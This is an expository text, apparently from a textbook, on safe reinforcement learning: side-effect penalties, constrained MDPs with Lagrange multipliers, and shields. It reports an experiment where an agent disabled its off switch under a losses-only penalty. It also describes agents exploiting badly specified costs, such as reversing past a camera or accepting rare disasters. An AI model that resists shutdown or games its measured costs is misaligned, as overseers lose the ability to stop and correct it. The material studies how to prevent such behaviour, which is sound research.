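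This measure is less sensitive to the amount of damage than it appears. Suppose a house has ten vases, each either intact or broken, and the agent can otherwise go anywhere. Breaking one vase makes half of all states unreachable, for a deviation of 0.5. Breaking a second rules out half of the remaining states, which adds only 0.25, and breaking the tenth adds about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that designers could give some states more weight than others. This could correct the problem, but someone would have to choose the weights.

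The experiments used a simple learner, trained in each environment with every combination of baseline and measure. Its performance was scaled so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. The table includes a third measure, attainable utility, which concerns rewards rather than states.

| Environment and undesired behaviour | No penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
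|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: removing the dish | Score 0.8 | Relative reachability and attainable utility score 0 | All near 1 | All near 1 |
| Vase: putting it back on the belt | Score 0.98 | All do well | Five of eight versions put it back | All do well |
| Box: pushing it into the corner | Score 0 | Only unreachability fails | Only unreachability fails | Only unreachability fails |

In Sushi and Vase, the agent behaved well most of the time without any penalty, and adding the side-effect penalty caused the bad behaviour. The experimenters also tried eight values of $\beta$ for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. The failures are convincing because none of the eight values prevented them, but the successes are less convincing because a designer outside the laboratory has no hidden score to tune against.

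### Attainable utility

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation, which builds on relative reachability. It asks how well the agent could still pursue a set $\mathcal{R}$ of other reward functions if it switched to them now:

$$d_{AU}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s') - V_r(s)\big|.$$

$V_r(s)$ is the best return under reward $r$ from state $s$. The reward functions can be arbitrary and needn't resemble human goals. An agent that pushes a box into a corner can no longer score on any reward function that requires the box to be somewhere else.

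The absolute value means that the agent is also penalised for *gaining* ability. This mattered in an environment where the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the run before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty covered only losses, but left it alone when the penalty covered all differences. An agent that stays on can reach more than one that has been switched off, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage disabling the switch. However, penalising gains also makes the agent more reluctant to make improvements its designer would welcome.

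These early tests used tiny grids. Computing exact relative reachability requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other, and the 2018 experiments also used a perfect model of what happens when the agent does nothing. In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried attainable utility in much larger, randomly generated environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules. Preserving the agent's ability to pursue just one randomly generated reward was enough to avoid many side effects, with a modest loss in task performance. This is an encouraging sign that the method may not need much computation, though the environments were still grids.

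### Delayed effects and future tasks

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break whatever the agent did. Designers therefore add inaction rollouts, which simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing after its last action and compare that with what would have happened if it had not taken that action.

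*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where rollouts fail to prevent a side effect. An agent has to open its front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. The rollout penalises the agent for the future breakage when it opens the door. After that, the breakage is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door and lets the vase break.

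The ordinary inaction baseline handles this correctly, because it still compares the house with one where nobody opened the door. The 2020 paper therefore recommends returning to that baseline and accepting that the agent may sometimes undo its own effects. Some of this offsetting is desirable, such as closing the door. To prevent unwanted offsetting, such as breaking the vase after rescuing it, the paper suggests changing the task reward so that the agent receives it in every state where the rescued vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue. The agent then loses future reward if it breaks the vase. This works if the reward per step exceeds the deviation penalty per step, and if the designer can specify which effects are part of the task.

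The paper also derives its safety term from a simpler idea, which is that side effects matter because someone may want the agent to do something else afterwards. The agent earns an auxiliary reward for states from which it could still complete a range of future tasks:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

Each future task $i$ is to reach a particular state. $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from $s$. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. A bonus for being able to return to the starting state is the special case with one future task.

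This reward has an interference problem as well, since an agent that takes the sushi away keeps open all future tasks that involve sushi. The paper uses it to define interference formally. Set the task reward to zero, and let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the expected discounted total of the auxiliary reward under policy $\pi$. Let $\pi'$ be the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. There is an interference incentive if some policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ satisfies

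$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

An agent with no task should have no reason to depart from the baseline policy, so any gain from departing must come from interfering.

The incentive is hard to avoid through the choice of future tasks. In a simple example with two states, doing nothing leads irreversibly from $x_0$ to $x_1$, but the agent can act to stay in $x_0$, which keeps both states reachable. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent has an incentive to stay unless $x_1$ is at least 100 times as likely as $x_0$ to be the next goal.

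The remedy adds an imagined reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents have reached the goal, so the task's value is $\gamma^{\max(N, N')}$, where $N$ and $N'$ are the numbers of steps the real and reference agents need. Since $\max(N, N')$ is at least $N'$, no policy can earn more than $\gamma^{N'}$ on any task, and the baseline policy earns exactly that. This proves that no interference incentive exists when every action has only one possible outcome.

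Krakovna and colleagues compared this with other auxiliary rewards, again on small grids. They added two puzzles in which the agent collects coins and may get boxes stuck on the way. The numbers are the average counts of interferences or side effects per run.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
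| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for being able to return to the start fails when the task makes return impossible, for example by using up a coin. The neural network, which estimates the values of future tasks instead of computing them exactly, made the largest puzzle feasible but left about a third of the side effects there. For the exact method, the experimenters chose the highest $\beta$ that let the agent earn the full task reward. For the network, they chose the highest that let it earn at least 90%. A designer can apply this rule without a hidden score.

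Chance makes the baseline harder to define. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase on 10% of days. The agent should leave the visitor alone on those days and not break the vase on the others, so the baseline has to be what would have happened on that particular day without the agent, not an average over all days. A simulator can replay the same random events without the agent, but it is unclear how to do this in a real house.

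Doing nothing can also be a poor default. If a car on a winding road stops steering, it crashes. A stepwise penalty that uses doing nothing as its baseline wouldn't penalize the car for spilling the passenger's coffee, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash. Following the road would be a better baseline, but then the designer has to specify a sensible default for each task, which is part of the work a general side-effect penalty was supposed to avoid.

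## Setting a limit on risk instead of a price

With a penalty, the designer chooses how much reward to subtract for each broken vase, and the number of vases broken depends on that choice. In a constrained MDP, the designer limits the number of broken vases, and the algorithm searches for a penalty that meets the limit. If the limit is an average of 0.05 broken vases per run, the courier's best policy takes each route on half of its runs, for an average return of 5.5. No fixed penalty makes this the only optimal policy, even if the designer knows the penalty the algorithm would find.

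### Counting visits instead of choosing actions

To solve a small constrained MDP exactly, we describe a policy by what it visits. Its occupancy measure gives each pair of a state and an action a share of the discounted visits:

$$\nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. The expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, $J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\, r(s,a)$, and the expected cost is the same sum with $c$ in place of $r$.

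Not every set of shares is possible, because an agent can only be in a state if it started there or moved there. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, the shares must satisfy

$$\sum_a \nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} \nu(s',a')\, P(s \mid s',a') \quad \text{for every } s.$$

The best policy within the limit $d$ therefore solves

$$\max_{\nu \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\, d$$

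and the visiting equations above. Each line only adds up unknowns multiplied by known numbers, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. To recover the policy, we take action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\nu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\nu(s,a')$. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives a readable account of the method, which goes back to Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs.

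The courier's problem has three unknowns, the shares of runs on which it takes the short route ($x_S$), takes the long route ($x_L$) or waits. The programme maximises $7x_S + 4x_L$ subject to $0.1\,x_S \le 0.05$. The limit caps the short route at half the runs, and the long route is the best use of the other half.

Without a limit, the possible shares form a flat-sided solid whose corners are policies that never randomise. A linear objective always reaches its maximum at a corner, so an ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that never randomises. A limit cuts through the solid and creates new corners partway along the old edges. The half-and-half policy is one of these, on the edge between always short and always long. Altman showed that with $n$ limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most $n$ states.

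Szepesvári notes that randomness can be hard to defend in applications such as self-driving cars because it raises questions of accountability. But forbidding it would force the courier to take the long route every time and lose 1.5 per run. Checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is also NP-hard, as Feinberg proved in 2000.

### The same state can call for different behaviour

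In an ordinary MDP, one policy is optimal wherever the agent starts. Szepesvári uses a two-state example to show that this fails once there is a limit. In the right-hand state, the agent can only stay, which earns 1 of the task reward and 1 of a second reward that the designer wants to keep at or above 0 on average. In the left-hand state, it can stay and earn 0 of both, or move right and earn 1 of the task reward and −1 of the second. He sets $\gamma = 0$, so only the first step counts.

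If the agent always starts on the left, every move to the right violates the limit, so it has to stay. If it starts on the left three times in four, the other starts leave room within the limit for some moves, and the best policy moves right with probability 1/3. If it starts on the left three times in five, that probability rises to 2/3. If it starts on the left at most half the time, it can always move right.

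The left-hand state is the same in all these cases, but the agent's best action there depends on how much of its allowance it uses elsewhere. A policy that meets its limit in training can therefore exceed it after deployment if the starting points shift, even if every transition probability stays the same.

### A price that adjusts itself

Nobody can list the states of a robot with cameras, so large problems need another approach. Most constrained learners use the Lagrangian, which puts the limit back into the objective at a price $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier:

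$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so maximising $L$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$. The algorithm repeats three steps.

1. Improve the policy under the reward $r - \lambda c$.
2. Run the policy and estimate its expected cost $J_c$.
3. Replace $\lambda$ with $\max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

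The price rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) uses this scheme with neural networks that learn a policy and its values, and adjusts the price more slowly than the networks. A fixed penalty is the special case $\eta = 0$.

Suppose the courier starts with a price of 0, a step size of 80 and enough training in each round to find the best route for the current price.

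| Round | Price | Best route | Breakage | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Short | 0.1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | Short | 0.1 | 8 |
| 7 | 24 | Short | 0.1 | 28 |
| 8 | 28 | Short | 0.1 | 32 |
| 9 | 32 | Long | 0 | 28 |
| 10 | 28 | Short | 0.1 | 32 |

From round 8 onwards, the robot alternates between the routes. Averaged over those rounds, it breaks a vase on 5% of runs and earns a return of 5.5, exactly matching the linear programme's solution. But it doesn't follow the half-and-half policy in any single round. A designer who stops training after round 10 gets a robot that always takes the short route and breaks twice as many vases as the limit allows. A smaller step size makes the price swing less, but the robot still switches fully from one route to the other.

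Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, saw the same thing in a simulated walker that had to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Within a single training run, the agent swung between walking normally and lying on the ground. The learning curves looked stable when averaged over several runs, because the swings happened at different times.

### Why the best price gives the right value

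Let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies at price $\lambda$. $D(\lambda)$ is never below the best return within the limit, because the Lagrangian subtracts nothing from the return of a policy that keeps $J_c \le d$. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that minimizes $D(\lambda)$. For the courier, the short route scores $7 - 0.05\lambda$ and the long route scores $4 + 0.05\lambda$. The higher of these two scores is lowest at $\lambda = 30$, where both equal 5.5. The best return within the limit is also 5.5, so the duality gap, the difference between the two values, is zero.

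Altman had proved this for finite problems. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) extended the proof to continuous states and actions. Their result requires that rewards are bounded and that some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The result isn't obvious, because expected return is not concave in the action probabilities, and non-concave problems often have a duality gap.

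The proof depends on how the best return changes with the limit. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for a strict limit and a loose one, some policy has that average as its occupancy measure. Return and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure, so this policy's return and cost are halfway between those of the original two. It therefore meets the limit halfway between the strict and loose ones, and the best return at that limit is at least the average of the best returns at the other two. The best return is thus a concave function of the limit, and concavity together with Slater's condition rules out a duality gap. For the courier, the function is $4 + 30d$ up to $d = 0.1$ and then stays at 7. Its slope is the multiplier, so below $d = 0.1$, allowing one more percentage point of breakage raises the best return by 0.3 per run.

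Paternain and colleagues also show that a neural network loses little if it can closely approximate every policy. If the action probabilities in each state are off by at most $\epsilon$ in total, the visiting shares are off by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This bound is small for short horizons, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$ it is 1, half of the largest possible difference.

A gap can also reappear when the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities and asks for a policy that works even in the worst case over a range of possible values. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is positive and shrinks to zero when the range narrows to a single known value.

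### The right price still leaves a tie

The two problems have the same best value when the penalty is 30, but training the courier with a fixed penalty of 30, without the adjustments, may not produce the best policy within the risk limit. Szepesvári calls the assumption that it will the scalarisation fallacy.

| Penalty per vase | Always short | Half and half | Always long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 4.1 | 4.05 | 4 |
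| 30 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 31 | 3.9 | 3.95 | 4 |

The short route is optimal when the penalty is below 30, and the long route is optimal when it is above 30. At 30, both routes and every mixture of them are optimal, so the reward gives a learner no reason to prefer the half-and-half policy to always taking the short route. A designer who tunes the penalty by halving the interval after each run will approach 30 without ever seeing a run with 5% breakage.

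Computing the multiplier more accurately doesn't avoid the fallacy. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. So if every optimal policy of the constrained problem randomises, the fixed penalty must give the same value to at least one policy that doesn't solve the constrained problem. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy earns zero on average, including always playing rock. Only the evenly mixed strategy still earns zero after the opponent adapts.

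The price doesn't depend on how strict the limit is. The courier's multiplier is 30 for every limit strictly between 0 and 0.1, so a designer who allows breakage on 1% of runs would use the same penalty as one who allows it on 9%. Massiani and colleagues make this point with an agent that can stay put for no reward or take a rewarding action that ends in failure. If we treat this as a single choice with $\gamma = 0.1$, taking the risky action with probability $\theta$ gives a return of $0.1\theta$ and a discounted risk of $0.1\theta$. If the limit on risk is 0.01, the best $\theta$ is 0.1. With a penalty $p$ for failure, the return becomes $0.1\theta(1 - 0.1p)$. At $p = 10$ this is zero for every $\theta$, so never failing and always failing are both optimal.

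A zero-risk target avoids the problem, so any penalty above a finite threshold works. Forbidding failure altogether amounts to removing every action that leaves the safe set. The result is an ordinary MDP, which has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise or depend on where the agent starts. Moskovitz and colleagues note a related exception when the limit is close to the lowest or highest value any policy can reach. One reward then dominates, and a fixed combination of the rewards comes close to the right answer.

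Many more policies can tie than in the courier example. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitoring robot with a base and two regions to watch. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to base. It should spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at base. It can achieve this by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability at every step, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each place.

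We can replace the requirements with fixed bonuses for time in each region, with a step at base worth 1. If both bonuses are below 1, the robot returns to base at every opportunity and spends half of its time there. If one bonus is above 1 and higher than the other, the robot goes to that region and never leaves. The correct multipliers set both bonuses to 1, so every step earns the same wherever the robot is. Every policy is then optimal, including one that ignores a region completely, so the multipliers don't help to choose a policy. In the courier's tie, waiting is still suboptimal.

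Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a broader result about the task of maximising one reward once another has reached a threshold. No single reward can rank all policies in the same order as this task does, unless the two rewards already rank policies alike, no policy gets above the threshold, or every policy reaches it. Ranking all policies correctly is a stricter requirement than having the right optimum. Skalse and Abate note that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for some reward. However, finding that reward may require already knowing the policy.

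### When no price comes close

The courier's correct policy is at least among the winners at a price of 30. Other problems have solutions that lose at every price. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien give an example in *Position*. The task is to choose a number $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ that minimises $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. Since $\cos x$ falls as $x$ grows, the best choice is the largest one allowed, $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. With a fixed penalty $c$, the quantity to minimise is

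$$\cos x + c \sin x.$$

This curve is shaped like an arch, so its lowest point is at one end. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which violates the limit. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which is far stricter than necessary. At $c = 1$, both ends are equally low, and every point between them is higher.

The Lagrange multiplier for this problem is $\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$. Using it as the penalty puts the correct solution at the top of the arch, where the penalised loss is highest, so a perfect optimiser would rank that solution last. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the penalised loss is about 1.15 at the correct $x$, 1 at $x = 0$ and 0.58 at $x = \pi/2$.

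Randomising would remove this failure. An agent that picks 0 on half of its runs and $\pi/2$ on the other half has an average sine of 0.5 and an average cosine of 0.5, which meets the limit on average and beats the 0.87 of the best single choice. Mixing fills in the arch, just as averaging occupancy measures removes the duality gap. A reinforcement learner that can randomise freely therefore encounters ties, while a designer who needs one deterministic result, such as a single classifier or a route that customers can predict, may still encounter the failure.

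This can happen in the courier example too. In the building where the long route breaks a vase on 6% of trips, no breakage penalty makes the robot take that route. But if the designer sets a breakage limit of 0.06 per trip and forbids randomized policies, the long route is the best policy, with a return of 4.

But if the robot may randomise, the limit doesn't select the long route either. Taking the short route on 60% of runs and waiting on the rest also gives 6% breakage, and it returns 4.2. The robot meets its limit by leaving two parcels in five undelivered. Adding a second limit, that at most 10% of parcels go undelivered, changes the best mixture to 75% long, 15% short and 10% waiting, for a return of 4.05. This policy is still strange, but it takes the long route on most runs. Designers who adopt limits usually need one for every outcome they care about, because the optimiser will sacrifice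 any outcome they leave out if that raises the return.

### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. One reason is the cosine example, and another is the work of tuning. A penalty coefficient controls a trade-off rather than the level of the constraint, so a designer has to train a model, measure the level it reaches, and try again with a different coefficient. In a task that required at least half of a network's parameters to be zero, a bisection search needed seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of the target.

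Ramirez and colleagues also trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they instead used the same 20 values as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier, 15 did. The Lagrangian solution was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the penalised solution closest to the target. They concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might find a coefficient that works, so the experiment shows only that the useful range is narrow. The Lagrangian method took about 5% longer per run.

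Results from reinforcement learning support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Tessler and colleagues limited the average torque of simulated robots to 25%. For one running robot, a fixed coefficient of 0.00001 left torque at 41%, and 0.1 cut it to 14% but destroyed the reward. The adaptive method earned more than half of the unconstrained reward with torque at 27%, slightly over the limit. But on a walking robot, the fixed coefficient of 0.1 gave both less torque and more reward than the adaptive method. They tested only three positive coefficients, spaced very far apart, while a careful designer would try values closer together.

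The remaining argument concerns accountability and doesn't depend on any experiment. If a team promises that the courier robot will break a vase on at most 5% of runs, anyone can measure whether the promise is kept, and raising the limit to 8% is a visible decision. If the team has only a penalty, lowering it from 35 to 25 looks like routine tuning, even though the robot would go from never breaking a vase to breaking one every ten runs.

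According to *Position*, penalties suit soft preferences and stand-in measures with no natural threshold, where a limit would draw a sharper line than the problem has. Its argument also doesn't cover the classical penalty methods of numerical optimisation, which penalise only the amount by which a solution exceeds the limit. In the courier example, a penalty of $50 \times \max(0, J_c - 0.05)$ on the policy as a whole gives the short route 4.5, the long route 4 and the half-and-half policy 5.5, so the correct policy scores highest. An ordinary reward can't express this penalty, because the penalty depends on the average over many runs and not on what happens in any one of them.

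Other objections concern whether a limit is worth the trouble, even if it is the right goal. A fixed penalty is simple, and moderate tuning often gives an acceptable result. Constrained training may oscillate or diverge, and the usual fixes add settings of their own. A model that meets its limit on training data may also break it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues reply that penalties share the last problem and that the others are reasons to improve constrained methods. This reply is fair when the requirements really are non-negotiable. They also say that a poor coefficient means solving the wrong problem, whereas a poor step size only means solving the right one badly. That distinction is useful when choosing a formulation, but if the courier is deployed after round 10 with its limit unmet, it causes the same breakages whether the step size or the coefficient was at fault.

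### Getting a usable policy out of the algorithm

The simplest fix for the oscillation is to keep every policy from training and draw one at random at the start of each run. For the courier, drawing from rounds 8 onwards gives the half-and-half policy. The theory supports this well, since the averages converge even when the policies don't. But storing every policy can take a lot of space, because a neural network policy may have millions of parameters. Averaging the networks' parameters to get a single network doesn't solve this, because it doesn't average their behaviour. If one network takes the short route and another takes the long route, their average might drive into the wall between the two.

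Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the switching but have it happen during deployment. They treat the multipliers $\lambda$ as part of the state and train one policy $\pi(s, \lambda)$ to act optimally for every value of $\lambda$. They do not adjust $\lambda$ during training. Once deployed, the agent measures the constrained quantities, updates $\lambda$ by the usual rule and acts on the new value.

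Suppose the courier does this after every delivery, with a step size of 20. A broken vase raises the multiplier by $20 \times 0.95 = 19$, and a delivery without breakage lowers it by 1. When the multiplier passes 30, the robot switches to the long route until it comes back down. Each breakage takes 19 clean deliveries to offset, so in the long run the robot breaks no more than one vase per twenty deliveries. The multiplier acts as a memory of how far the robot is over its allowance. Memory can also replace randomness. The monitoring robot could meet its targets exactly by repeating a fixed cycle of base, first region twice, base, second region twice, but it would have to remember its place in the cycle.

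With probability 1, the agent meets its limits on average over an endless run, and its average reward is at most $\eta B^2/2$ below the optimum. Here $B$ is the largest possible difference between a single measured cost and the limit, which is 0.95 for the courier robot. With a step size of 20, the bound on the shortfall is about 9. This is uninformative because the robot earns only 5.5, although its actual return would be much closer to the optimum. A step size of 0.1 reduces the bound to 0.045. But if the price starts at 0, it takes about 6,000 deliveries to reach 30, and during that time the robot breaks about 600 vases instead of the permitted 300. Starting near the expected price avoids most of this.

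Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested the method on an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 test runs, each 200,000 steps long, met all four requirements. A standard Lagrangian learner can in principle also keep running after deployment, but it has to relearn its behaviour whenever the price crosses a threshold. On the three-place monitoring task, relearning took about 8,000 rounds, during which the violation kept growing. Both approaches have to measure the cost in deployment to update the price, so a courier would need to detect when it has broken a vase.

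A third group of methods makes training itself settle on the right mixture. Most published algorithms change the price slowly and the policy quickly. Szepesvári suggests doing the reverse. In his simulation of a problem with one state and two actions, only the slower of the two settled, so the usual speeds left the policy swinging between its extremes. He hadn't seen a complete proof that the reversed version works in general.

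Moskovitz and colleagues change the direction of each update instead. An ordinary gradient method follows the current slope. Their optimistic method follows twice the current slope minus the previous one, to estimate the next slope. In a simple game where one player picks $x$ to minimise $xy$ and the other picks $y$ to maximise it, ordinary updates spiral away from the solution at zero, while optimistic ones spiral towards it. The policy and the price both have to use the new rule, because the pair can keep circling if only one does. A designer therefore can't fix the problem by changing the price update alone.

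Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, proved convergence rates for the final policy rather than for an average over training. One of their methods is optimistic, and another adds a small bonus for randomness, which breaks the ties. Suppose the courier earns a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy (a standard measure of unpredictability) of its choice of route. At a price of 30, the best policy then takes each route half the time. At about 30.85, the best policy takes the short route on only 30% of runs. Each mixture is now optimal at its own price, though the bonus biases the policy slightly towards randomness. They also show that a designer can make the final policy meet the real limit by training against a slightly stricter one.

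*Position* recommends the simpler fix of adjusting the penalty weight in response to the current violation as well as the accumulated total. With enough of this damping, the Lagrangian method found the correct answer to the cosine problem at every limit tested from 0.1 to 0.8, where plain updates fail to converge.

A multiplier that never stops rising usually means that no policy can meet the limit. Ding and colleagues give a bound that helps a designer recognise this. If some known policy stays below the limit by a margin $\xi$, the correct multiplier is at most the difference between the best return within the limit and that policy's return, divided by $\xi$. The long route stays 0.05 below the courier's limit and returns 4, so the multiplier is at most $(5.5 - 4)/0.05 = 30$, which is its exact value here. If the designer knows only that waiting is safe, the bound is 110. A multiplier of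 several hundred would then point to a fault in the learner or in the risk estimates.

### Loopholes in the limit itself

The exact optimum of the constrained problem can still be a policy the designer doesn't want, because a limit on expected cost treats many small accidents and one rare disaster alike if their expected costs are equal. Suppose the cost is the number of broken vases, and the courier robot finds a shortcut that takes 2 steps and passes a cabinet of 50 vases. One time in a thousand, the robot knocks the cabinet over and breaks them all. The expected cost is $50/1000 = 0.05$, exactly at the limit, and the return is 8, so the robot takes the shortcut every day.

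Skalse and Abate show that an ordinary reward can't in general correct this by penalizing runs with large losses disproportionately. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, two rewards that rank all possible runs in the same order have returns that differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor. This rules out the usual formulas for risk aversion, which are nonlinear functions of the return. The designer can instead limit a different quantity, such as the probability of losing more than one vase in a run, or set a separate limit for the cabinet.

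A limit on the average over runs can also leave some people with more risk than others. Suppose the robot works equally often in two buildings. In both, the short route breaks a vase one time in ten, but its return is 3 higher than the long route's in the first building and only 1 higher in the second. Under a combined limit of 0.05 broken vases per run, the best policy always takes the short route in the first building and never in the second. The first building's tenants then lose vases at twice the limit. A separate limit for each building prevents this but lowers the total return.

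A limit also doesn't penalize harm below it, so the optimal policy causes as much harm as the limit allows whenever that earns even a little more reward. If the owner shortens the long route until it returns 6.9, the short route earns only 0.1 more. The constrained robot still takes the short route on half of its runs, which gains an average of 0.05 per run and breaks one vase every twenty runs. If a vase is worth 20, the average loss from breakages is 1 per run.

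A penalty equal to the real loss would stop that, but in the original building a penalty of 20 would send the robot along the short route every time. Using both a penalty and a limit works better. With a penalty of 20 per broken vase and a limit of 0.05, the robot takes each route half the time in the original building and always takes the long route in the renovated one. The penalty makes the robot take each vase into account, and the limit caps the total risk if the designer has set the penalty too low.

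Neither helps if the cost measures the wrong thing. A limit of zero on vases seen by the front camera would make the robot reverse past them, just as the penalty on sightings did, and breakages would still triple. The multiplier wouldn't reveal the problem, because it rises only when the recorded cost exceeds the limit.

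## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

With a penalty or a limit, the courier robot can still drive past the vase, and it usually does during training. A shield prevents this by blocking or replacing unsafe actions before they take effect, without changing the task reward. Control engineers call a shield a safety filter.

A failure penalty has to grow with the reward for taking risks, but a shield works the same way whether the reward for a delivery is 10 or 10,000. Oh and colleagues point out that a designer has to build the shield only once for any number of tasks, as long as the list of failures and the way the robot moves stay the same. But the designer has to work out beforehand which actions are unsafe.

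### Building a shield from rules and a model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to construct a shield automatically. The designer supplies a safety specification, which is a set of rules about what must never happen, and an abstraction, which is a simplified model of the environment. The abstraction lists everything that might happen next but needs no probabilities.

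One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, while up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. This last rule concerns a sequence of actions, so a list of forbidden water levels couldn't express it.

The program treats the problem as a game. The agent picks actions, the environment picks any outcome that the abstraction allows, and the agent loses if it ever breaks a rule. The program starts with all the states in which no rule has been broken. It then repeatedly removes any state in which every available action could break a rule or lead to a removed state, until there are no more to remove. The remaining states are the safe set, and the shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes stay in that set.

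The game for the tank has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It keeps the valve open below 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres. Checking only one second ahead would allow the valve to be opened at 97 litres, and the tank could then overflow before the valve was allowed to close.

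Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action would risk breaking a rule whatever the agent did afterwards. The action may still be safe in the real environment, so a rough abstraction can lead to unnecessary blocking.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

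A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. The agent's policy doesn't have to account for a post-posed shield, so a designer can add one after training.

A post-posed shield needs a rule for choosing the replacement action. It can use the same action every time, such as waiting, or the agent can submit a ranking of actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

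With either placement, the shield and the environment together form an ordinary MDP, so Alshiekh and colleagues can carry over the usual convergence results under two conditions. First, if the shield has a memory, such as the number of seconds since the valve last moved, the agent must be able to observe it. Otherwise the same water level would sometimes allow an action and sometimes not, for no reason the agent could see. Second, the rule for choosing replacement actions must stay the same throughout training.

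### Which optimum survives

Convergence is only useful if the policy that the agent converges to is a good one. Oh and colleagues identify that policy for an ideal filter. Let $\Omega^*$ be the safe set, and let $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ contain the actions in state $s$ whose possible outcomes all lie in $\Omega^*$. A filter $\phi$ turns a proposed action $a$ into an executed action $\phi(s,a)$. They call it perfect if

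$$\phi(s,a) \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \;\text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \;\text{ for every } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

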